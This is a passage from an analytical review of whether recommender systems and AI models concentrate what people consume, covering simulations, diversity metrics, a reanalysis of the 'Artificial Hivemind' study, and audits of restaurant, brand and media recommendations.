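| Random | 229 | 0.410 | 8.0% | 0.612 |

The collaborative filter made choices slightly more even, the opposite of what Matt and colleagues had expected. They attribute this to the filter never learning from new choices. It drew on the choices of 32 earlier participants, so a track couldn't gain recommendations by selling well during the experiment. This fits the two-urn model, in which a small lead becomes lasting only if the sales record keeps growing. It also matters for assistants, if they don't keep learning from their users' choices.

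Exposure did not predict consumption well. The content-based filter's recommendations were far more concentrated than the random ones, yet people's choices were almost equally spread in the two groups. Each participant saw five recommendations and chose five tracks, and recommended tracks made up only 8 to 16 per cent of all choices. With the bestseller list, the combined share of the slowest-selling 95 per cent of tracks fell from 71.2 to 67.8 per cent, but the Gini barely changed because choices were spread more evenly elsewhere.

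The differences between algorithms are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. Matt and colleagues resampled each group's purchases 1,000 times and then ran a t-test on the resampled Gini values. Resampling doesn't add participants, so the test can make small differences between groups of about 100 people look more certain than they are. The experiment is better evidence that a static collaborative filter doesn't necessarily concentrate choices than that it reliably spreads them.

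### Simulating the loop for two years

None of these experiments ran a feedback loop for long. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of feedback, starting from real Amazon purchases and from listening records on the music site Last.fm. The Amazon data covered 1,021 users and 1,448 items, and the Last.fm data covered 366 users and 9,254 artists. They tested eight algorithms and retrained each one every simulated month on its users' choices.

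The adoption rate in this simulation corresponds to $r$ in the two-urn model. It is the probability that a user picks from a list of 20 recommendations rather than from a mixture of popular items, personal favourites and unfamiliar items. The simulation used adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent.

After two years, individual diversity was generally higher at high adoption rates, slightly on Amazon and clearly on Last.fm. Aggregate diversity mostly fell on Amazon as adoption rose. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the Gini coefficient of total purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. Coffee, the most popular item, sold 36 per cent more at an adoption rate of 80 per cent than at 20 per cent, while electrical outlets sold 86 per cent less. The distribution of total listening on Last.fm changed much less.

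At every fixed adoption rate, however, individual diversity fell month after month. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent increase in individual diversity is "illusory". This revises their earlier conclusion, drawn from Amazon data in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), that the feedback loop increases individual diversity.

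"Illusory" is too strong, because individual diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed recommendations. It fell along a similar path at all the other rates, so the decline can't be due simply to people following recommendations. It may come from how the simulated users choose for themselves, since 80 per cent of the items they consider are either generally popular or personal favourites. Isolating the effect of recommendations requires comparing adoption rates at the same point in time, and that comparison usually shows more individual diversity with higher adoption.

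The measure of individual diversity is also questionable. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate a Gini coefficient over only the items each user has consumed. A listener who plays one artist 100 times scores 0, which counts as perfectly diverse. Playing that artist 90 times and ten new artists once each raises the score to 0.81. The score can therefore rise when someone explores more, and fall when someone only spreads their plays more evenly over the same artists. The researchers recognise the second problem for SpectralCF on Last.fm, where they attribute the fall to people shifting their attention among artists they already played.

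### What is well supported and what varies

The evidence is easier to compare when the baseline is explicit. For the 2026 simulation, the table compares adoption rates after two years.

| Evidence | Baseline | One person's range | Everyone's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar, standard filter | No recommendations | Narrower | Narrower |
| Fleder and Hosanagar, discounting filter | No recommendations | Wider | Slightly narrower |
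| Lee and Hosanagar, retail trial | No recommendations | No consistent change | Narrower |
| Holtz and colleagues, podcast trial | Popular podcasts | Narrower | Wider |
| Matt and colleagues, static collaborative filter | No recommendations | Not reported | Slightly wider |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, Amazon | Nobody follows recommendations | Mostly slightly wider | Mostly narrower |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, Last.fm | Nobody follows recommendations | Wider on their measure | Little change |

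The best-supported finding is that collaborative filters that learn from sales can make total consumption more concentrated than it would be without recommendations. A large randomised trial found this in a shop, and the two-urn model shows how feedback between sales and recommendations could increase the concentration. Good evidence also suggests that personalised recommendations spread total consumption more widely than showing everyone the popular items. The two findings are compatible, and which one applies depends on what people would have seen otherwise.

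The range of what individuals consumed, however, grew in some studies and shrank in others, and the retail trial had too few repeat buyers to settle the question. This evidence doesn't establish either the common claim that recommenders keep narrowing what each user consumes or the claim that they generally broaden people's tastes.

How much recommenders affect total consumption depends on the combination of algorithm and catalogue. Before the simulated loop began, SpectralCF recommended less than 2 per cent of the Amazon items but 57 per cent of the Last.fm artists, more than any other algorithm tested. High accuracy does not always come with high concentration. SGL, the most accurate algorithm on the Amazon data, recommended 71 per cent of the items.

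## What counts as an "item" in an assistant's answer?

A streaming service recommends films from a list, so an analyst measuring concentration can count the films. An assistant writes paragraphs, which can contain several kinds of item. If a user asks how to sleep better, it might recommend a book on insomnia, cite a hospital's website, claim that afternoon coffee delays sleep, and take the view that people should change their habits before trying pills. The analyst could count any of the four, and the results could differ, because an assistant that always cites the same website may still recommend many different books.

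### Four possible units

The easiest unit to identify is a thing the assistant names, such as a book or a restaurant, because it usually has a fixed name. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models questions such as "Name a tree" and told them to reply with one word. A program converted the replies to lower case, stripped the punctuation and kept only the last word, so "A common color is blue" counted as "blue". It also merged plurals with singulars, and variants such as "t-rex" with "tyrannosaurus". The answers could then be compared by exact match, so nobody had to judge how similar they were.

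The way a question is asked affects the result. When Parikh asked for a tree, oak made up about 95 per cent of the answers whether or not he required a one-word answer. But the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh when the models could answer freely, because the one-word rule favours painters known by one name. Diamond made up 30 per cent of the answers to "Name a gemstone" and 88 per cent when the question asked for "a precious stone".

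A cited source is also easy to identify, because the answer contains a link, but the analyst still has to choose between counting pages, websites and publishers. If dozens of newspapers print the same news agency report, a count of websites makes one source look like dozens. The choice also mattered for YouTube's coronavirus recommendations, where few videos but about half of the channels came up on more than one day. Citations show only where the assistant sent the user. It may have read other pages without citing them, and an answer written from memory has no links to count.

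Claims have no standard identifier, so the analyst has to split each answer into separate statements and then decide which statements in different answers match. "Afternoon coffee delays sleep" and "avoid caffeine for eight hours before bed" overlap, but the second sets a time limit and also covers tea. Counting them as one claim makes assistants' answers look more concentrated than counting them as two. Wright and colleagues have nonetheless compared 27 models at the level of individual claims.

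Viewpoints are the hardest items to count, because an answer can express one through its emphasis or through what it leaves out. An answer can also describe five views on a wealth tax and favour one, so the analyst must decide whether to count the views it mentions or the one it favours. Researchers sometimes use another language model to assess viewpoints. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) used one to rate the diversity of perspectives in groups of answers. The model often gave lower ratings to badly written text, so such ratings may partly measure the quality of the text.

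### Counting without a catalogue

Coverage and the Gini coefficient both require a catalogue. If an assistant has to choose from a list of 100 restaurants, that list is the catalogue. For "Name a tree", the catalogue could be every tree that any model named, every tree in a field guide or every tree species known to botanists. All three are defensible, but they give very different results.

In the ten-film example, adding 90 films that the service never recommended raised the Gini from 0.54 to 0.95. In general, if the Gini is $G$ for $n$ items, and the analyst adds never-recommended items until there are $N$, the new value is

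$$G' = 1 - \frac{n}{N}(1 - G)$$

Here that is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.46$, or about 0.95. The table applies the formula to four catalogues, with the same 100 recommendations each time.

| Catalogue | Coverage | Gini | Top item's share | Herfindahl | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 8 films that were recommended | 1.00 | 0.43 | 40% | 0.23 | 5.7 |
| The original 10 films | 0.80 | 0.54 | 40% | 0.23 | 5.7 |
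| 100 films | 0.08 | 0.95 | 40% | 0.23 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 films | 0.008 | 0.995 | 40% | 0.23 | 5.7 |

An analyst who can choose the catalogue can therefore get almost any Gini above 0.43 from the same data.

If each assistant's catalogue contains only the answers it was observed to give, the Gini can put two assistants in the wrong order. Suppose one assistant names oak half the time and maple the other half. Its Gini is 0, which means perfectly even. Another spreads its answers over eight trees in the same proportions as the eight recommended films, so its Gini is 0.43. The second assistant scores as more concentrated even though it names four times as many trees. Measured against the same list of 100 trees, the two-tree assistant scores 0.98 and the eight-tree assistant 0.95, which is the right order. The formula gives the same order for any shared list that includes every tree either assistant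 named. The Gini can therefore rank assistants against a common list, but its value means little if the length of that list is arbitrary.

An analyst can calculate the top-k share, the Herfindahl index, entropy and the effective number without a catalogue, but these measures can't show what an assistant leaves out. Coverage requires an actual catalogue, and so does the Gini if its value is to be interpreted on its own. The effective number also depends on how many answers the analyst collects, since eight answers with one item each can't produce an effective number above eight.

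### Several items in one answer

Recommendation lists usually have a fixed length, but an assistant may give one suggestion in one answer and ten in the next. The analyst therefore needs to distinguish the range of suggestions within an answer from the range across all answers.

Suppose a question has five reasonable viewpoints. Assistant A explains all five to every user, giving them equal space. Assistant B gives each user only one, and each viewpoint goes to a fifth of the users. Assistant C gives everybody the same one. If $S_a$ is the entropy of the viewpoints within answer $a$, and there are $M$ answers, the effective number within an answer is

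$$D_{within} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{a=1}^{M} S_a\right)$$

To calculate $D_{all}$, the effective number of viewpoints across all answers, the analyst averages each viewpoint's share over the answers, weighting each answer equally, and takes the exponential of the entropy of those averages. The ratio $D_{all}/D_{within}$ measures how much the answers differ. It is 1 if they all contain the same mixture of viewpoints.

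| Assistant | Within an answer | Across all answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone gets the same five viewpoints | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| B: each user gets one of the five | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C: everyone gets the same one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A count across all answers can't distinguish A, whose users each see the whole range, from B, whose users each see a fifth of it. If we instead compare answers with each other, A and C come out equally uniform, because each gives all its users the same thing. Many studies measure how similar answers are to each other, and by that measure a balanced overview repeated to a million people would look as narrow as a single opinion repeated to a million people.

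### When the wording varies

Assistants can express one idea in many ways. Exact matching would count "time is a river" and "the hours flow like a stream" as different answers, so researchers have to measure how similar answers are instead.

One option is to compare the letters. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes a measure that breaks each answer into overlapping sequences of four characters, then divides the number of sequences two answers share by the number that appear in either. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" express different ideas but count as fairly similar, with a score of 0.41, because they share 7 of 17 sequences. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow like a stream" express the same idea but count as completely different because they share no sequences.

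Another option is to sort answers into groups. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a trained model judges whether two answers are functionally equivalent. Each answer joins the group of an earlier equivalent answer, or starts a new group if there is none. The score is the number of groups divided by the number of answers. Like coverage, it ignores how large the groups are. Fifty answers in two groups score 0.04 whether they split 25 to 25 or 49 to 1, although the effective number of groups is 2.0 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

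The order of the answers can also affect the grouping. Suppose the model classifies "time is a river that steals our days" as equivalent to both a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. If that answer comes between the other two, all three end up in one group, but if it comes last, there are two groups.

The most common option uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. For $n$ answers with embeddings $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, researchers usually report the average over all pairs:

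$$\bar{c} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(z_i, z_j)$$

The average cosine similarity between pairs of answers resembles the Herfindahl index, the chance that two randomly drawn recommendations match. If the similarity were 1 for two answers with the same idea and 0 for two with different ideas, the average would be almost exactly that index.

Two answers to the same question score above 0 even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Suppose that pairs with the same idea average 0.9 and pairs with different ideas average 0.7. An overall average of 0.8 then looks like strong agreement but means that half of the pairs match. If pairs with the same idea averaged 0.85 instead, the same 0.8 would mean that two-thirds match. The overall average is hard to interpret unless the analyst knows the averages for both kinds of pairs.

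Cosine similarity also depends on text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With one embedding model, the average similarity rose from 0.904 when they kept the first 10 words to 0.968 when they kept 150. With another it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, and with a third it barely changed.

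An update that makes an assistant wordier could therefore look like a narrowing of its ideas. As an easy check, Liu and Shu propose replacing every text with a random one of about the same length and repeating the analysis. Any pattern that remains must come from length. An earlier study by Liu found that conservative comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberal ones changed much less. The random replacements reproduced 81 per cent of that difference.

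Parikh ran into a similar problem in a pilot. An embedding measure ranked Baidu's Ernie 4.5 as the most unusual model, but the difference came from its wordiness and formatting. When Ernie had to reply with one word, each of its answers matched at least one other model's.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) holds that no single measure captures diversity, and it specifies a set of word-based and embedding-based measures in advance, which prevents researchers from picking whichever one gives the result they want. But using several measures helps only if they have different faults. Liu's Reddit finding held up under several statistical designs, all of which used the same length-sensitive similarity scores.

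### The "Artificial Hivemind" study

The best-known attempt to measure how similar assistants' answers are uses embeddings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, for requests that allow many good answers, such as writing a motto or giving a tip for managing a team. They found 26,070 such requests and gave 100 of them to more than 70 language models. They collected 50 answers per request from each model, using settings meant to allow variety.

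The detailed results cover 25 models. In 79 per cent of cases, the 50 answers that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to different requests, which served as the baseline, averaged between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Rewording the requests made little difference, as answers to the same wording averaged 0.821 and answers to two wordings of the same request averaged 0.781.

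Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked for a motto, two models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so their match is weak evidence that separate companies' models converge. More surprisingly, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

In one example from the study, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings and reported "just two primary clusters", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They also tried a sampling method meant to increase variety. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but most answers stayed similar, and they concluded that developers need to address the problem in training.

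### The reanalysis

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested these claims on 750 new time metaphors from 15 mostly newer models, and on answers from 43 of the original models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Besides using embeddings, they had a language model, Claude Fable 5, record what each metaphor compared time to. As a check, a separate instance, given only the text, labelled 100 answers from each collection. Its labels for whether a river was present matched the first set for all 100 of the new answers and 98 of the original ones.

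| Comparison | New answers | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |

The percentages can add up to more than 100 because some answers offer several metaphors. In both collections, one metaphor dominates and many others are rare. Weaving ranks third or lower in both. The two-dimensional map had probably made the answers look simpler than they were. For each of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, such a map captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation in the new answers' embeddings.

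The "two clusters" description was wrong, but the correction doesn't mean the answers are more diverse. A pool in which 90 per cent of answers mention a river is more concentrated than one split evenly between rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this, but they think the rare metaphors matter for the remedy, since models that already produce alternatives might produce more of them if prompted to.

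How diverse the answers look depends heavily on how the analyst counts answers with several items. Of the 750 new answers, 132 offered several metaphors to choose from, and these came from only five of the 15 models. If every metaphor counts once, the effective number is 6.23. If only answers with a single metaphor count, it is 1.86. If only the first metaphor in each answer counts, which the published breakdown allows, it is about 2.6.

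The original answers are a more extreme example because one model responded with long brainstorming lists. Its 50 answers, about 2 per cent of the total, contained 37 per cent of all the comparisons. Including that model raises the effective number from 2.05 to 7.11. Giving each answer one vote, divided among its items, limits this distortion.

The choice of unit matters just as much. Schaeffer and colleagues also recorded the point each answer's metaphor made about time, for instance that no moment can be kept. The river answers in the new collection made 49 distinct points, with an effective number of about 15. The same answers are therefore highly concentrated if the unit is the thing named (the metaphor) and fairly varied if it is the claim (the point about time). Nothing determines how finely to divide either unit. A coarser labelling could merge oceans and tides with rivers, and a finer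 one could split rivers into several kinds.

Time was also a favourable example for the original study. The most common idea appeared in 68 per cent of a sample of metaphors about time and 72 per cent of those about change, but only 23 per cent of those about nature. Across the 12 topics, the effective number of ideas ranged from 1.6 for change to 4.9 for nature.

The most damaging criticism concerns the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones, such as a blurb for a new religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any system or group of people that stays on topic will score above that baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded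 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program decided which ideas were different. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

Schaeffer and colleagues still find a gap. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with the sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for different ideas. That ratio may be unreliable because it may compare averages with individual pairs. The original text calls the 61.2 per cent a share of pairs, but the chart it describes seems to show averages over each model's 50 answers, like the chart behind the 79 per cent figure.

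A better test of cosine similarity is whether it scores a pair of answers with the same idea higher than a pair with different ideas. It did so about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Cosine similarity therefore carries some information about ideas, but not enough to count them.

An experiment with prompts gave a similar result. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of diversity nearly tripled, from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea became less common, but more answers also could not be classified. Much of the apparent gain in diversity may have been in style rather than ideas.

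Jiang and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits in their original paper, writing that the contrast between rivers and weavers might oversimplify creative expression and that embeddings might not capture all of its variety. Length is probably a smaller problem for their study than for the Reddit one. Liu and Shu reviewed 14 studies that compared texts without tracking change over time and used either a commercial embedding service, as Jiang and colleagues did, or a model trained to compare sentences. They rated none of them as medium or high risk.

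### What concentration remains

The critique does not undermine the finding that the river metaphor dominates, because that finding comes from reading the answers, not from a similarity threshold. It is less clear that assistants' answers are more concentrated than people's. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of people given the same request might do so nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this with a small online survey but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

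Parikh's census has a human baseline, though only for much simpler questions. In older studies, American students listed as many members of a category as they could, and Parikh used the first one each student gave. For 14 categories with complete human data, each model's most frequent answer was counted once. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The students were a narrow group, mostly tested around 2004, so a broader sample of people would probably have given a wider range of answers.

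Giving each model one vote hides any variation in its answers to different users, but the gap remains when all of its answers count. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students' first responses.

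## Do assistants recommend the same few things to everyone?

Restaurants are a better test of concentration than one-word questions about trees, because a restaurant loses customers if assistants send people elsewhere. Analysts can also list almost every restaurant in an area and look up how many people visit each one. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro used such data to audit restaurant recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco.

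### The restaurant audit

Chen and colleagues invented 320 users by combining eight age groups, five household income levels, two sexes and four kinds of residence, from locals to tourists. They tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3. Each model recommended ten restaurants to each user in each neighbourhood, once from memory and once from a list of 100 real venues, which made nearly a million queries in total.

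When the models answered from memory, 31.1 per cent of the different names they gave matched no real venue nearby. They made up more restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer visits and fewer Yelp reviews. On average, a model never named 94.2 per cent of the real food venues within five kilometres of the neighbourhood's centre to any user.

When given the list, the models almost entirely stopped inventing restaurants, but 41.5 per cent of the candidates still did not appear in any of a model's 320 answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models select narrowly even when they have the information they need. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the list gave only names and addresses. If a model's training data had included nothing about a noodle shop, the list would show that the shop existed, but not whether it was any good. A stricter test would supply the menu, prices and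 reviews of all 100 venues.

The lists did differ between users, in predictable ways. The venues recommended to users with the highest incomes had 36.8 per cent fewer visits than those recommended to users with the lowest incomes, and cost more than twice as much. Some of this difference is reasonable, since richer people can afford more. But when Chen and colleagues gave all users of GPT-4o-mini the same generous budget, eight of the 13 differences they had found between groups remained.

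Newer models named more of the venues. GPT-4o-mini named 2.3 per cent of them from memory and GPT-6 Luna named 8.9 per cent, while Google's newer model named about twice as many as its older one. Giving GPT-6 Luna web search did not improve its coverage in any of the five cities and significantly reduced it in three. With search, it invented significantly fewer restaurants in only two cities. Chen and colleagues tested search with only one model, so other search tools might do better.

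### How much the design explains

The figure of 94.2 per cent partly reflects how few names the models had room to give. With ten names for each of 320 users, each model had 3,200 slots per neighbourhood. If there are $N$ venues nearby, and $N$ is more than 3,200, even a model that never repeats itself must leave out at least this share of them:

$$1 - \frac{3200}{N}$$

With 10,000 venues, this floor is 68 per cent. But a floor of 94.2 per cent would require about 55,000 venues within five kilometres, which is implausible, so the models must also have recommended many of the same venues repeatedly. Chen and colleagues ran a regression to explain why the share was higher in some neighbourhoods. The number of venues nearby had the largest coefficient, nearly six times the next largest. We would expect this if a model has a limited stock of names for each area, however many restaurants the area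 has.

The count also overstates how many chain branches the models ignored. The models gave names without addresses, and Chen and colleagues matched each name to a single venue. When several venues had the same name, they chose the one nearest the neighbourhood's centre. If a model recommended Starbucks, one branch counted as named and all the others as ignored, although a customer could go to any of them.

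In both settings, Chen and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among likely continuations, to 0. If a model slightly prefers one bistro to another for the last place on its list, every user sees that bistro at temperature 0, while at a normal temperature some would see the other. The audit therefore misses some of the variety that real users get. However, the researchers also told the models every user's age, sex and income, which people rarely mention when they ask where to eat. People who leave out these details may get more similar lists than the invented users did.

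A shortage of slots can't explain the 41.5 per cent, because 3,200 slots are enough to name each of the 100 candidates 32 times. Picking at random would almost certainly have named them all, while a model that ignored the user's profile would have picked the same ten every time and left out 90 per cent. The tested models named about 58 of the 100 on average, so the result depends on how much the profiles vary. If some users had asked for Thai food and others for somewhere to take small children, the models would probably have named more.

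Some of the omissions were also sensible, since the candidates included coffee shops and the prompt asked for restaurants. Chen and colleagues don't compare the models' coverage with a baseline such as a search engine or a guidebook, which would also leave out many venues if it had 3,200 slots.

### Blind spots that models share

The five models overlooked many of the same venues. Of the candidates, 18.8 per cent never appeared in any model's recommendations, compared with 2.0 per cent expected if each model had overlooked venues independently. Another 24.2 per cent appeared at least once in every model's recommendations, compared with 4.3 per cent expected. The expected figures imply that a typical model missed about 46 per cent of the venues rather than 41.5 per cent. Using 41.5 per cent would lower the first expected figure from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent, so the gap is large either way.

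The five models left out partly different venues, though. More than half of the venues that a typical model never recommended appeared in at least one other model's answers, so a restaurant that one assistant never mentions can still get customers from another. If all five had left out the same venues, more than 40 per cent of the candidates would have been missing from every model's answers.

Models can also easily agree more than they would if they chose independently. Five food critics would overlook some of the same venues too, because they would agree that a doughnut counter is a poor choice for dinner. Testing whether the models agree more than the critics do would be more informative.

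Part of the agreement could come from the order of the list. Chen and colleagues drew one random sample of 100 candidates per neighbourhood and gave it to every model for every user, and they do not report shuffling it. If several models give too little weight to the middle of a long list, they will all miss whichever restaurants are there. One simple check, described in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025), is to shuffle the candidates several times and measure how much the model's ranking changes. Accurate models need this check too, because Bito, Ren and He (2026) found in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* that a model's consistency across reorderings can diverge from the quality of its recommendations.

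A product's position on a page can strongly affect whether a model picks it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had three models shop on a mock website that showed eight products in random order, in two rows of four. Their estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would pick the one at the top left 37 per cent of the time and the one at the bottom right 4 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash those on the right, but all three favoured the top row. Telling the models to ignore position did not help much. A shared position bias like this could cause models to miss the same restaurants in the restaurant audit, even if they did not otherwise favour the same ones.

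Position is less likely to explain which kinds of restaurants did well, since the candidates were a random sample. Chen and colleagues estimated how a venue's features affected the odds that a model would ever recommend it, and the number of Yelp reviews was a far better predictor than the Yelp rating. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of reviews (on a logarithmic scale) raised the odds by 39 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for spending per transaction, 12 per cent for visits and 2 per cent for the rating. But all these features together explain little of the difference between venues, with a pseudo-R² of 0.048 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

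### Why chains would lose customers

Chen and colleagues think these results show that the models amplify existing popularity, but their simulation partly contradicts this. They assumed that a tenth of restaurant visits in each neighbourhood would follow the models' recommendations instead of people's current habits. The average McDonald's would then lose about $42,000 in revenue a year, while the average independent restaurant would gain about $14,000.

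The regression measures whether a venue ever gets a recommendation, and a busy venue is somewhat more likely to get one. In the simulation, however, a venue gains visits only if its share of recommendations is larger than its current share of visits. A very busy burger restaurant therefore needs a very large share of recommendations to keep the visits it has, and the models tend to recommend more expensive places.

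An example shows how recommending the same few things affects concentration. Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 restaurant visits a week, with 400 going to a burger chain and 50 to each of 12 independents. An assistant recommends only three of the independents, equally often.

| | Now | A tenth of visits follow the assistant | All visits follow the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the burger chain | 400 | 360 | 0 |
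| Visits to each recommended independent | 50 | 78 | 333 |
| Visits to each of the other nine | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Effective number of restaurants | 8.7 | 9.2 | 3.0 |

The assistant's recommendations are far more concentrated than people's visits, with an effective number of 3.0 restaurants against 8.7. Yet if a tenth of visits follow the recommendations, total visits become slightly more even, because the assistant draws customers away from the market leader, a burger chain. If everybody follows them, visits become much more concentrated. The assistant has no bias towards the most popular restaurant, so treating its high concentration as popularity bias would wrongly predict that the burger chain gains customers.

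In the middle column, the 12 independents gain 40 visits in total, but nine of them lose customers. The average gain of $14,000 in the audit could hide the same pattern, since many independents never get a recommendation.

The dollar amounts are also less certain than the direction of the shift. The simulation assumes that people are as likely to follow an assistant's advice when buying a quick coffee as when going out to dinner. They probably ask mostly about dinner, in which case coffee shops and fast-food chains would lose less than they do in the simulation.

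### Brands and products

How concentrated recommendations look can also depend on whether the analyst looks at one question or many. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) put 250 questions about five industries to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro, five times each, and recorded which of ten selected brands per industry appeared in each answer. In February 2026, the Gini coefficient of the brands' shares averaged 0.30, and in every industry it was lower than the Gini coefficient of the companies' sizes. For business software, it was 0.19 for the brands' shares and 0.81 for the companies' sizes.

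For single questions, the answers were much more repetitive. In 204 of the 250, at least one brand appeared in 80 per cent or more of the answers. More than half of the possible combinations of question and brand never occurred. The same few names come up whenever someone asks for a good customer database, but a question about project planning brings up others, so the average over 50 questions hides the repetition that a buyer with one question sees. The Gini coefficient also covers only the ten brands that the research team chose, so it can't show whether the models leave out smaller companies. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company called Rankfor.AI as well as a university, and may have a commercial interest in the subject.

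As with the restaurants, the overlap between systems was substantial but far from complete. All three had the same top brand for 57.2 per cent of the questions in February and 60.8 per cent in September, more than chance would produce. GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which answered without searching the web, agreed with each other more often than either did with Perplexity, which always searches.

Allouah and colleagues' shopping experiment found larger differences. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, while the other two models each chose it about 25 per cent of the time. Two stapler brands never sold. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales moved substantially between products, and the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. An update can therefore change the choices of all of a model's users at the same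 time, whereas the tastes of a conventional shop's customers change gradually and at different times.

### Films, music and books

Researchers can compare assistants directly with ordinary recommenders on films, music and books by running both on public records of what people liked. In *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, an early test, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) gave four models the films a user had watched, asked for ten more, and compared the popularity of the recommended films with that of the user's own. Three of the four models were less biased towards popular films than the best collaborative filter. GPT-4's typical recommendation was about 1.5 times as popular as the user's usual films, compared with about 1.9 times for the filter (assuming the published scores use natural logarithms).

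The models were also much less accurate than the filter. GPT-4's ten recommendations included a film from the hidden part of the user's history for only 8 per cent of users, compared with 41 per cent for the filter. Recommending less popular films is easy if they don't have to suit anyone, so it was a small achievement. Lichtenberg and colleagues did not measure whether different users got the same films. Their Gini coefficient described how unequal the popularity of the recommended films was, rather than how often each film was recommended.

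Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues measured both properties in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a July 2025 workshop paper, *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*. They gave the models each user's history and compared the first ten recommendations with those of conventional systems. The table compares GPT-4 with the most accurate collaborative filter. Popularity is the average number of users who had interacted with a recommended item, and the Gini values are converted from the paper's reversed scale to the ordinary one.

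| | Average popularity | Gini | Items recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, GPT-4 | 40 | 0.90 | 1,004 of 2,234 |
| Books, collaborative filter | 44 | 0.69 | 1,888 of 2,234 |
| Music, GPT-4 | 102 | 0.80 | 944 of 1,507 |
| Music, collaborative filter | 153 | 0.86 | 831 of 1,507 |
| Films, GPT-4 | 96 | 0.91 | 553 of 1,862 |
| Films, collaborative filter | 100 | 0.88 | 744 of 1,862 |

GPT-4's recommendations were less popular than the filter's in all three domains, but more evenly spread only for music. For books, GPT-4 recommended about half as many different titles as the filter and spread its recommendations much less evenly, even though the titles were slightly less popular on average. It repeatedly recommended books that were not the dataset's bestsellers. It was also more than twice as accurate as the filter on books, so the low popularity there doesn't come from poor recommendations,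 but it was clearly less accurate on films.

Whether GPT-4 recommends less popular items than another system depends on the system. The best content-based system for books recommended titles with an average popularity of only 7, compared with 40 for GPT-4. For film users with at most ten past ratings, GPT-4's recommendations were also more popular than the collaborative filter's, at 103 against 65. The film result is fragile because the published precision scores imply that there were only about 13 such users.

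It is therefore reasonable to claim that language models are less biased towards popular items than collaborative filters are, but the evidence comes from old models and a few datasets. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the claim more generally but cites only one study for the comparison. According to the survey, fine-tuning a model for recommendation can also increase its popularity bias.

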